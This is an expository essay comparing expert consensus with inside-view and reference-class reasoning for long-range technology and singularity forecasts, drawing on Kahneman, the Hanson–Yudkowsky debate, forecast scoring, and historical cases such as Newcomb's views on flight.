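# Expert Consensus and Inside-View Reasoning as Guides to Long-Range Technology Forecasts

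## What is being compared, and how a forecast is judged

Long-range technology forecasting tries to predict what machines will be able to do decades from now, and when. A ministry planning power stations needs such forecasts, as does a firm deciding whether to build a chip factory. There are broadly two approaches. One is to rely on expert consensus, the view that most specialists in a field hold, as far as its literature, panels and surveys reveal it. The other is to take an inside view, which means reasoning from the parts, causes and plan of the particular case. The most ambitious form of this is first-principles reasoning, which uses basic laws or mechanisms to work out what is possible and then what is likely. Much of the recent argument over the two approaches concerns a technological singularity, a period in which machine intelligence would drive technology to advance far faster than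 ever before.

The obvious way to compare expert consensus with inside-view reasoning is by their track records. This comparison requires care because experts often take inside views themselves, and because no one can check a forecast about 2060 until then.

### The textbook team

The standard illustration of the inside view is a failure that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he persuaded officials in Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course in judgement and decision making. His team included experienced teachers, some of his psychology students and Seymour Fox, dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education and an expert on curricula. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had written a detailed syllabus, a couple of chapters and a few sample lessons. Kahneman then asked everyone to write down privately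 how long it would take to hand the ministry a finished draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years, with most around two.

Kahneman next asked Fox how other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished. The rest, as far as he could recall, had taken seven to ten years from the comparable stage. He rated this team slightly below average. The team carried on, and the book took eight more years. By then Kahneman had left the country and the ministry had lost its enthusiasm. No school ever used the book.

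The forecasts on the slips of paper were inside views. Fox's second answer was an outside view, a forecast based on how similar past cases turned out, setting aside the particulars of the current one. The similar cases are called the reference class. Fox already knew their record when he wrote his slip, yet his first forecast was among the optimistic ones.

The story is weak evidence, as Kahneman admits. The reference class came from one man's memory, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of the result a fluke. His more modest claim is that the method supplies a "baseline prediction", the guess one would make knowing only the case's category. One then adjusts the guess up or down using other details. For example, someone guessing the height of an unknown woman in New York should start from the average for women in the city, and raise the guess on learning that her son plays centre for his school's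 basketball team.

In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US defence research agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) argue that detailed knowledge of a plan leads people astray partly because they overlook how small risks combine. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather doesn't stop work. Each mishap is unlikely, but if ten independent things could go wrong, each with a one in ten chance, the plan has only about a 35% chance of avoiding them all (0.9 to the tenth power). People who picture a plan step by step tend not to do this calculation, and even after they add a safety margin, their estimate stays too close to their first figure.

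Their remedy uses both kinds of information. The forecaster picks a reference class, finds its average, makes an intuitive estimate of the case at hand, and then judges how well such intuitions usually predict. The last step pulls the intuition back towards the average:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes, 1 for perfect foresight and 0 for none. Suppose a publisher expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. If the publisher can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time, ρ is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6, and the corrected forecast is 8,800. Kahneman and Tversky suggested this correction to improve practice, but no systematic trial supported it.

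The method needs a distribution of past outcomes, and Kahneman and Tversky wrote that long-term forecasting always lacks a directly relevant one. Their examples of essentially unique problems included the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. To work around this, they suggested estimating England's share of the world market for personal urban transport in 2000, for example, by starting from its then-current share across many technologies and adjusting for its changing place in world trade. This helps but still leaves a good deal to judgement. Choosing the reference class also takes judgement, because a broader class offers more cases but they resemble the new one less closely.

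Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, wrote that, given equal intelligence and skill, the outside view is "much more likely to yield a ...". Robin Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, quoted that line to a futurists' mailing list and asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process that would produce an innovation instead of looking up how long similar ones took. Others doubt that the lesson applies that broadly, and *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* limits it to cases as alike as balls from one barrel.

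### Who is speaking, and how they reason

People often confuse who makes a forecast with how it is made. The forecaster may be a domain expert, who has specialist knowledge of the subject, or a superforecaster, a generalist chosen for a record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within a year or so. Futurists make a living or a reputation by describing the far future, and outsiders have neither specialist training nor a forecasting record. Any of these people can reason from the particular case, from a reference class or from a trend.

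Fox did two of the three in one meeting. The estimate on his slip of paper was an expert's inside view. The figures he later gave, 40% and seven to ten years, were an expert's outside view, which required expertise because nobody else in the room knew those cases. Some professionals routinely take the outside view. *The outside view* mentions that planners of the Edinburgh Tram and London's Crossrail railway used reference-class forecasts.

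*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) is an example of forecasting from a trend. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected machines or enhanced humans of greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved so steadily for decades. Extending a curve resembles an outside view in that it ignores the details of how the next chip will work, but the choice of which curve to extend and the belief that hardware is what limits intelligence both come from a model of the case. Vinge's account of what would follow, in which smarter minds build still smarter ones on ever shorter timescales, was entirely an inside view.

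The contrast between experts and the inside view is muddled, because a survey of specialists may collect a few hundred inside views, a few hundred estimates based on half-remembered reference classes, or an unsorted mixture of the two. The term "outside view" has also broadened. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*, a glossary entry from the effective altruism community's discussion site, notes that some people use it for any judgement that takes account of what other people think. By that definition, deferring to experts is always an outside view, however the experts reached their answer. The older, narrower definition leaves open whether the experts themselves took an inside or an outside view.

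Formal scholarship improves on the judgment of a clever individual who knows the field, mostly by adding ways to catch mistakes. Researchers publish claims with their evidence, so motivated rivals can look for errors and other laboratories can repeat the experiment. This works well for measuring how fast a battery degrades, but badly for a forecast like "machines will match human workers by 2060", which no one can test by repeating an experiment. Critics can attack the reasoning behind such a date and insist on clearer definitions, but they can't give the forecaster practice, since a specialist may make only a handful of these forecasts in a career and retire before the first comes due.

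Knowing what is hard about a problem is a different skill from knowing when someone will solve it, and AI researchers are an example. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports a large survey, states that its participants have no known unusual skill at forecasting, and that seemingly unimportant changes in the wording of a question changed their answers a good deal. The same passage still ranks them among the people best placed to make an educated guess, because they know the technology and have watched it develop.

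### Marking a forecast

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If someone gives a hundred ranges for unknown quantities and is 98% sure of each, about two should miss the true value. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky drew on, more than a quarter typically did. Ranges missed more often when people knew less. People missed the air distance between London and Tel Aviv 15% of the time, but this rose to 28% for New Delhi and Peking, which are about as far apart, even though people gave wider ranges for the unfamiliar pair.

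Weather forecasters were the exception. The next day's temperature fell outside their predicted ranges almost exactly as often as it should have. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to repetition and prompt feedback, since meteorologists see the same pattern of signs repeatedly and soon learn what followed. People forecasting the technology of 2060 have neither repeated cases to learn from nor prompt feedback.

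A well-calibrated forecast can still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a person who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. Judging skill therefore requires a baseline, a simple rule such as "no change", "the trend continues" or "as often as in the past", which the forecaster must beat.

The Brier score puts a number on this. For each yes-or-no question, take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average over all the questions:

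Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25. Squaring the error rewards honesty, because someone who believes an event is 70% likely does best, on average, by saying 70%.

Suppose Anna and Boris each forecast whether three events will happen in the coming year. The baseline is a rule that gives each event a one-in-three chance, because about a third of similar events have happened in the past. One of the three events, a rocket flight, happens, and the other two don't.

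| Question | Outcome | Anna | Squared error | Boris | Squared error | Baseline | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a new rocket reach orbit? | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 | 33% | 0.44 |
| Will a certain drug win approval? | No | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 | 33% | 0.11 |
| Will a driverless taxi service open in a certain city? | No | 80% | 0.64 | 40% | 0.16 | 33% | 0.11 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.22** | | **0.11** | | **0.22** |

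Two of Anna's forecasts were almost exactly right. Her one confident mistake accounts for almost all of her error and leaves her level with the baseline, a rule that uses no information about rockets, drugs or taxis. Boris, who was never very confident, has about half the baseline's error.

But three questions are weak evidence of who forecasts better. If the taxi service had opened, Anna would have scored 0.02 and Boris 0.18, so a single outcome would have reversed their ranking. The problem is severe for long-range forecasts, which are few and take decades to resolve. Their outcomes also tend to be correlated, since one surprise, such as a very cheap battery, can decide a dozen of them at once.

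A predicted date also has to be stated precisely before anyone can score it. "Around 2045" is too vague, but "10% by 2035, 50% by 2045, 80% by 2060" can be scored because each part gives a probability for a yes-or-no question. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That forecast can turn out wrong, but it is only partly specified because he gave no probability.

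### What “singularity” means, and how to check a forecast of one

The word "singularity" has at least three senses, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, complained that people conflate them. The oldest is accelerating growth, in which technological change feeds on itself and so keeps getting faster. Henry Adams, an American historian, derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal extraction in 1904, as *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) recounts. The second is the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965. The third is a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Vinge compared it in 1983 to the centre of a black hole, in a passage that *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026)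 quotes, and ten years later called it a point where "our models must be discarded". Yudkowsky noticed that the mild versions of these ideas support one another but the strong versions conflict. For example, anyone who extends today's hardware curve to 2099 is denying both that the future is unpredictable and that an intelligence explosion would bend the curve.

A checkable forecast of accelerating growth names a quantity, a threshold and a date. William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, supplied the first two with economic growth above 20% a year, at which output doubles in less than four years. He also listed signs to expect along the way, such as a rising share of national income going to capital. *Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, follows those signs under written rules for what counts as evidence, and warns that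 signs consistent with explosive growth don't prove that it is coming. The most checkable forecast is from 1960. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and predicted that it would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the forecast was wrong.

If a measure of machine intelligence grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth would be faster than exponential. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that rising growth rates needn't make the measure infinite at any finite date. Whether growth counts as faster than exponential often depends on the measure, so a forecaster has to fix the measure beforehand.

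A forecast of an intelligence explosion must also state the event from which time is measured. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked researchers whether, if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. That question is nearly specific enough, but it leaves open how to measure "technological progress". Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* also distinguishes between an explosion that better software alone could drive, one that also needs better chip designs, and one that needs AI to improve chip production as well. A forecast of the software-only version could be wrong even if the slower version involving all three came true.

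The horizon claim is awkward to judge because it is a prediction that predictions will fail. It could be tested with the Brier score by setting a date after which forecasters who used to beat the baseline on one-year questions would stop beating it. Vinge instead gave a date for the arrival of superhuman intelligence and expected unpredictability to follow from it.

Some people now say that the singularity has already happened. Sam Altman, the head of the AI developer OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon", and later claimed that the singularity had arrived (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). According to *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), Silicon Valley's leaders mean a turning point at which AI drives change faster than humans can keep up. That definition doesn't specify a rate of change or a threshold, so two people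 could watch the same decade and disagree about whether the claim was true.

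## Arguments about when to trust experts and when to trust a model of the case

### What makes an expert's judgement skilled

Some experts are very good, while others with just as much experience do worse than a simple formula. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. They couldn't at first say how they knew, but researchers who took them through particular cases found that they were responding to specific signs, some of which had never appeared in the medical literature. Clinicians did much worse in a 1970 study, in which 29 of them tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using personality test results. The researcher fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because the clinicians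 were inconsistent.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) covers both cases. Gary Klein, a psychologist, had spent much of his career documenting the good intuitions of firefighters and other professionals, while Kahneman had spent his documenting bad ones. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that competence depends on both the task and the person. Researchers who thought poorly of experts had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, while those who admired experts had mostly studied static subjects such as physics. Shanteau found skill among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and grain inspectors, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they are skilled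 at some parts of their jobs and not at others.

Kahneman and Klein settled on three conditions for trusting expert judgement. The environment must be regular, so that signs visible now go with what happens later. The expert needs long practice at the same kind of judgement, and each judgement needs quick, clear feedback. Skill is still possible when chance plays a part, as in poker, where players never know the next card but good bets win more often than bad ones. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, found that the predictability of the weather explained the accuracy of temperature and rain forecasts very well, and that differences between tasks were much greater than differences between forecasters.

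An expert's confidence is weak evidence that these conditions hold. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain about each new candidate.

### Long-range forecasting against the three conditions

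Kahneman and Klein say that long-term political forecasts and predictions of individual share prices are made in "zero-validity" environments, where outcomes are effectively unpredictable. They argue that if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had each been conceived as a girl, history would have taken a different course, but nobody could say which.

Some technological progress is more regular than that. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, separate progress by "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. Grind is fairly predictable because the efforts of many engineers average out, as they did for decades in the steady shrinking of transistors. It is much harder to predict when a new insight will come. One of their examples was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Its age suggested to them that it probably wouldn't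 be solved soon.

A common rule of thumb says that if a problem has been open for T years and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will be solved within the next t years is about t/(T + t). For a problem that was 153 years old in 2012, the chance of a solution within 14 years is 14/167, or about 8%. The rule uses only the problem's age, so its estimate doesn't change when a powerful new tool is on its way. Human-level AI is also hard to forecast because nobody can list the missing insights, or say whether any are missing.

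A clearer problem is that AI researchers get little practice at long-range forecasting. They do get practice at predicting whether next month's experiment will work, but Kahneman and Klein describe how skill at such short-term tasks makes people confident about long-term ones. Similarly, an auditor who is good at checking unpaid invoices may be poor at spotting fraud, and neither the auditor nor the client can easily tell where the skill ends.

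Feedback on a thirty-year forecast comes too late to help, and it can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He tested his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands in between, he infected them and made his hunches come true. A technology forecast can also bring about the outcome it predicts. If chip makers adopt a predicted rate of progress as their target, they may reach it for that reason, and the forecaster won't learn whether the reasoning behind the forecast was sound.

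Armstrong and Sotala checked predictions of AI's arrival against a longer list of task features drawn from Shanteau's work. Only one was clearly favourable to expert performance: people expect such forecasts to contain errors. Their data seemed to confirm that experts would forecast poorly, because experts' dates looked just like laypeople's. However, Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that result to a spreadsheet mistake, and both men agreed. The task features still give reason to expect poor performance, but they don't measure it.

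The three conditions apply to intuition, meaning the date that comes to mind when someone asks for a forecast. They matter less for an explicit model, because other people can check its steps even if its author has never made a successful forecast. Engineers, for example, knew a good deal about the first Moon landing before it happened. So a specialist's written argument about 2060 deserves as much trust as its premises, though the same specialist's intuition deserves little on its own.

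### Hanson and Yudkowsky on method

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length about how much trust is warranted. The argument started with Hanson's 2005 question to the futurists' mailing list about overestimating technical change.

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that there is no outside view of AI's arrival. He argued that taking an outside view requires past cases that are close to independent draws from a single distribution, and a reference class that is obvious before anyone has an answer in mind. Kahneman's textbook team had such a class in other teams writing a curriculum. Someone who looks for a class after forming an opinion will tend to find one that agrees with it. Hanson had proposed taking past events that forecasters had called unprecedented and counting how many happened and how long they took. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson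 could as easily have picked predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N, and asked why he had chosen this class instead.

Hanson answered that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on it, much as simple linear formulas often beat sophisticated human intuition. The research on formulas is solid. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, most of them in medicine and psychology, in which mechanical prediction did better than human judgment in 63, about as well in 65 and worse in only 8. But they also list what a formula requires, including a body of similar cases and little chance that changing conditions will make it obsolete. Forecasts of a singularity meet neither requirement, so Hanson was applying this evidence well beyond the cases it supports.

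Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* (June 2008) argues that people stick with the inside view even after a warning because it shows off what they know, and that they justify themselves by calling their own case exceptional. During the dotcom boom, for example, people said that the old rules of business no longer applied. Hanson told readers to expect similar excuses about AI and recommended "a wary open mind".

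This warning is useful but awkward as an argument, because people defending a truly exceptional case would also say that it was exceptional. *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), a mock-Platonic dialogue by Yudkowsky, attacks the argument. His Plato claims that life and death give rise to each other, as sleep and waking do, and that our souls therefore survive in Hades. When his opponent objects that death differs from sleep, Plato accuses him of making excuses, like a software manager who insists that his project will be on time because his programmers are better. The opponent asks why life shouldn't instead resemble a candle, which burns down and stays out. He says that two people who each find a different reference class "self-evident" have no way to settle the matter, whereas two people arguing about internal causes may at least find something to test. Plato ends with a strong reply, that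 people who argue about causes may simply be converging on a shared mistake.

The two men returned to the subject that November in a series of blog posts that includes Hanson's *Friendliness Factors* (2008). Yudkowsky now divided problems into three kinds. When every part is precisely predictable, as with a Moon rocket, people can use a "strong inside view" to calculate a result that nobody has seen before. The outside view works better when a problem resembles many earlier ones and people are habitually optimistic, as with writing textbooks. For something new, whose underlying causes have changed, he recommended a "weak inside view", which means picturing the causal process and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only when the arguments strongly favor one side.

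His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers, thinking at human speed, produced that record. He argued that if minds running a million times faster took over the work, progress should speed up, whatever the past trend. He gave no new doubling time and no date for AI.

The example is persuasive, but "ought to" rests on the unstated premise that the problems wouldn't get harder faster than the minds sped up. Each generation of chips is harder to design than the last, and designers already need more computing power just to keep up the old pace. Yudkowsky also admitted that he couldn't think of a historical case in which this sort of reasoning had clashed with a plain extrapolation, so the weak inside view had no track record.

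Hanson rejected the contrast between "surface" and "deep" reasoning. He wrote that all reasoning about new things uses abstractions, which keep some details and drop others. A hammer's weight and volume matter to someone carrying it in a toolbox, for example, while its colour matters to someone hanging it on a wall. For Hanson, the question was which abstractions suit the problem. His own came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them for decades, while Yudkowsky had developed his own and few others had adopted them. Hanson has continued to make this criticism, and *Vet Abstractions* calls untested concepts his main criticism of discussions of AI risk.

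Yudkowsky responded with the example of Socrates drinking hemlock. One can predict that it will kill him because it has killed other people, or because of what its poison does to nerves and muscles. Only the second method works for a poison that nobody has ever drunk. He thought that grouping AI with farming and industry decided most of the question before any extrapolation began.

Yudkowsky's and Hanson's conclusions differed less than their methods. When Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if his historical pattern broke, Hanson put the chance at between a quarter and a half. They also argued about whether hand-written programs or emulations of scanned human brains would reach machine intelligence first. The strongest systems of 2026 came from a third route, neural networks that learn from large amounts of data.

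Yudkowsky's last major complaint in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* was that people use the phrase to end arguments. Experiments show that students predict when they will finish their homework more accurately if they recall when they finished last time and ignore their plans for this time. Yudkowsky argued that this doesn't justify ignoring arguments about how a self-improving AI would work. Hanson called the complaint unfair because he had spent more time than most people engaging with those arguments. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually try to stop the discussion, but stood by his criticism of the 2008 post.

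Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows where Hanson and Yudkowsky differ. Suppose a reference class gives an event a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19. If an argument about the mechanism is four times as likely to look this convincing when the event will happen as when it won't, the odds become 4 to 19, and the chance rises to about 17%. Someone who uses only the reference class treats that ratio as one instead of four, which gives the argument no weight. Hanson claims that people are bad at judging the ratio and nearly always set it too high. Yudkowsky claims that the 5% may be no more reliable than the argument, because someone had to choose the reference class.

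### One event in four classes

A singularity fits into at least four reference classes, and people have proposed all of them in earnest.

| Reference class | Record of its members | Forecast for a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Prophecies that a new world, good or terrible, is about to begin | By the usual count, none came true | It won't happen |
| Past growth transitions, such as farming and industry | The whole economy began to grow much faster | Another jump in growth, spread across many people and firms |
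| Ordinary new technologies | Most took decades to develop and spread | A slow arrival and no sharp break |
| AI researchers' promises | Excitement, then disappointment | Human-level AI arrives long after its builders say it will |

The blogger taw, whom Yudkowsky was answering in 2010, used the first class to dismiss the singularity outright. Even if we accept the class, it doesn't justify a forecast of zero. One standard correction for small samples adds one success and one failure to the record, so 50 failures out of 50 would imply a chance of 1 in 52, or about 2%. The selection of cases is also suspect. Someone who said in 1780 that machines would transform human life would have been right, but lists of prophecies seldom include such forecasts.

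Hanson has used the other three reference classes at different times. In 2005 he used ordinary innovations. In 2008 he used past growth transitions to predict an economy that doubles in weeks, and to argue against "a basement AI taking over the world". In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) he compared the current AI boom to earlier ones and put human-level AI at least a century away. These positions are compatible, since one class concerns the size of the change and another its timing, but a reader who wants "the outside view" on a singularity has to choose which class to use.

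Experts' forecasts can give a very different date from a model built on what similar experts report about past progress. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* notes that researchers asked when human-level AI would arrive typically said thirty or forty years. Those whom Hanson asked about the past said their subfields had come only 5 to 10% of the way there in twenty years, which implies 200 to 400 years for the whole distance at a constant pace. However, Hanson's sample was small and gathered in conversation, and a constant pace is a strong assumption for a field whose funding and computing power keep growing.

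Yudkowsky said that if forced to play what he called "reference class tennis", he would choose a fifth class, containing the origin of life and the arrival of human design. In that class, people who expect things to carry on roughly as before end up looking far too cautious. He pointed out that everyone will know afterwards which class was right. Beforehand, the reason for preferring one has to come from a view about what drives the change, which is an inside view. Armstrong and Sotala suggest exposing this view by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would survive. If the industrial revolution depended on a fluke, for example, the dates of past transitions are little help in predicting when the next one is due.

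The phrase "outside view" makes the problem worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, complained in 2021 that people were using it for reference classes, trend extrapolation, averages of many models, deference to experts and even the hunch that a claim sounds too weird to be true. Good evidence supports some of these methods for some problems, but people were treating the rest as if they were equally well supported. He proposed dropping the phrase and naming the method instead. That would help, because a trend line and an expert survey can produce forecasts decades apart, and people can call either one the outside view.

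### Whether to defer

Most people who have to make decisions about AI can't build a good model of it and have no special talent for choosing reference classes. Gregory Lewis, a physician, argued in 2017 that they should mostly defer. His essay *In defence of epistemic modesty* holds that people should give their own opinion no more weight than that of anyone else equally well placed to judge. If two careful bookkeepers add up the same column and get different totals, for example, neither has a reason to favour a total merely because it is her own. Specialists are usually better placed than outsiders on technical questions, so an outsider who finds their arguments weak should suspect a misunderstanding. In Lewis's view, people can still form and share their own impressions of the arguments, while acting on a figure that takes everyone's judgement into account.

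Hanson made a similar case in a talk that Econlib summarised, saying that people who disagree with you are "usually more right than you think they are". He gave the example of doing a jigsaw puzzle, when he several times felt certain that he had tried every possible place for a piece and was tempted to conclude that many pieces were missing. He overruled the feeling because so many missing pieces seemed unlikely, and in the end only one was missing.

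In *Inadequate Equilibria*, published the same year as Lewis's essay, Yudkowsky replied that the reliability of a group of experts depends on its incentives. Share prices are hard to beat because anyone who spots an error can make money by correcting it. But the Bank of Japan's decision makers wouldn't profit personally from getting policy right, so Yudkowsky saw no reason to defer to them when he believed the bank was creating too little money. The bank later changed course, and he took the growth that followed as support for his view. However, he had sided with some economists against others, which is much easier to get right than inventing a theory of money.

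But anyone can tell a story about the bad incentives of people they disagree with. Hanson's *In bias, meta is max* (2008) quotes a review which found that people readily see bias in others while denying it in themselves, so learning about bias can make them more dismissive. Defenders of modesty therefore ask for a reason to discount the experts that doesn't rest on the disputed opinion, such as a poor forecasting record. They add that Yudkowsky relies on most of natural and social science without checking the incentives first.

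Forecasts for dates decades ahead lack the pressure that keeps share prices accurate, because nobody can make money this year by correcting a mistaken forecast for 2060. Experts may therefore drift towards whatever date suits their funding or reputation, which lowers the trust they deserve. This doesn't make an outsider's forecast more trustworthy, because outsiders get no feedback either.

### How much agreement is worth

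Agreement among experts is strong evidence only if they reached it separately. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is r, their average is as good as the average of this many independent forecasters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors of 100 experts have a correlation of 0.3, their average is about as reliable as the average of 3.3 independent experts. Adding another thousand would hardly help, because the effective number of experts can never exceed one divided by the correlation. Researchers who attended the same universities, read the same papers and watched the same product launches can easily make correlated errors. Kahneman and Klein describe the same effect in individuals, who become overconfident when flimsy, repetitive evidence fits together.

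Agreement also counts for less if the experts haven't studied the question. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Forecasting (with) AI* quotes AI researcher Andrew Critch, who warns against assuming that specialists in nuclear engineering or AI are also experts on human extinction. A forecast of a singularity draws on computer science, economics and the history of technology, and few people have worked seriously on all three. Reputation is a poor guide to who those people are. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* cautions against identifying experts by credentials or peer nomination without checking their performance.

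In a divided field, whether there is a consensus depends on the wording. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and many other prominent researchers signed a short statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. Within two weeks António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited the verdict of "scientists and experts". *Making AI Inevitable* objects that this hid deep divisions over both how dangerous advanced AI would be and whether it would transform society at all. The statement did not commit its signatories to a probability or a date. Hinton attributed the gap between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and described himself as "mildly depressed". Philosophers also disagree. Several prominent ones have defended the idea that self-improving machines would soon far surpass people, while Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that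 their case rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth.

Armstrong and Sotala reason that when large groups of qualified people reach opposite conclusions, their training can't be what produced those conclusions. An outsider can still look for a good track record, precise predictions and a willingness to change theories, but often won't be able to tell who is right. The outsider can at least find out what the two sides agree on. In 2008 Hanson listed several points he believed he and Yudkowsky agreed on, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century and that it deserved serious thought right away. But he gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he believed Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%.

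## Scientific controversies in which each method failed

An outsider who can't tell which side of a dispute is right can at least study older disputes that have since been settled. In some, eminent scientists dismissed something that happened within a few years. In others, specialists correctly rejected a dissenter's view, or a careful calculation from physical law gave a badly wrong answer.

### Newcomb and the flying machine

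Simon Newcomb, one of the most famous American astronomers of his day, thought that nobody could build a flying machine able to carry a person without some great discovery first. *Is the Airship Coming?*, his magazine article of September 1901, rests mainly on how weight and wing area change with size. If one machine is twice as long, wide and tall as another of the same design, it has eight times the volume and weight but only four times the wing surface, so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice as much. It would also have less engine power for its weight. Newcomb concluded that the smallest possible machine would fly first, that a watchmaker would build it, that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect, and that carrying a man would take "some new metal or some new force".

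The point about size is correct, and Newcomb noted that the condor, among the heaviest flying birds, was said to struggle into the air after a large meal. But it doesn't give the size of the largest machine that can fly. That depends on how much lift a square metre of wing provides at a given speed and how much power an engine delivers for its weight, and Newcomb estimated neither. Lift rises with the square of speed, so a machine with twice the load on each square metre needs to fly only about 1.4 times as fast. Newcomb specified only the wing, which he pictured as a metal sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and no heavier than a ton. The Wright brothers, whose engine gave about 12 horsepower, didn't need such a metal because they stretched cloth over a wooden frame and braced it with wire.

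Newcomb returned to the subject in another magazine on 22 October 1903. He wrote that only speed holds an aeroplane up, and asked how its pilot could ever stop without falling "a dead mass". Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints the passage, in which he notices that the pilot could tilt the wings further up but objects that this increases the air's resistance. Pilots land in much this way, because tilting the wing keeps enough lift for a gentle touchdown as the machine slows, and the resistance helps it slow. Glider pilots, including the Wrights, had already been landing for years. The brothers made their first powered flight on 17 December, eight weeks after the article appeared. Few people understood at once what they had done, even by the following March, when The Popular Science Monthly (1904) printed a survey of aeronautics.

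Newcomb had authority, but he argued from mechanics, so his forecast was an inside view that lacked the decisive numbers, though people often tell the story as one of authority against evidence. He supported it with a rough outside view, arguing that past wonders were no reason to expect one that people had "long sought and never found". Many others shared his conclusion. The inventor Hiram Maxim recalled that when he began his experiments, people generally didn't believe that a large heavier-than-air machine could ever lift itself. This was not a consensus of specialists, because the people who knew most about wings were building gliders and trying to fly.

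Newcomb's claim was also narrower than most retellings suggest. In the October article, as Today in Science History quotes it, he thought it "quite likely" that people in the twentieth century would discover natural forces that could carry them between continents faster than any bird. He wrongly ruled out flight with the materials and forces already known. When Harry Atwood flew from St Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* noted that Newcomb had thought it proved that "no possible combination of known substances" could achieve this.

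### Rutherford, Szilard and the chain reaction

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was "talking moonshine". Rutherford was the world's leading nuclear physicist and, unlike Newcomb, an astronomer, he was speaking about his own subject. The year before, researchers in his Cambridge laboratory had discovered the neutron and split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them.

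His arithmetic was sound. Each split lithium nucleus released about 17 million electron volts (a unit of energy for single particles), while an experimenter might give a proton one million or so. But only about one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus, according to Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) in *Nuclear Fission*, a history of how scientists reacted to its discovery. The experimenters therefore put in about six million times as much energy as they got out (100 million ÷ 17). The American physicist Ernest Lawrence called this "purely a matter of marksmanship", but the aim would have had to improve a millionfold. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) compares the method to running an engine on antimatter made in a particle accelerator.

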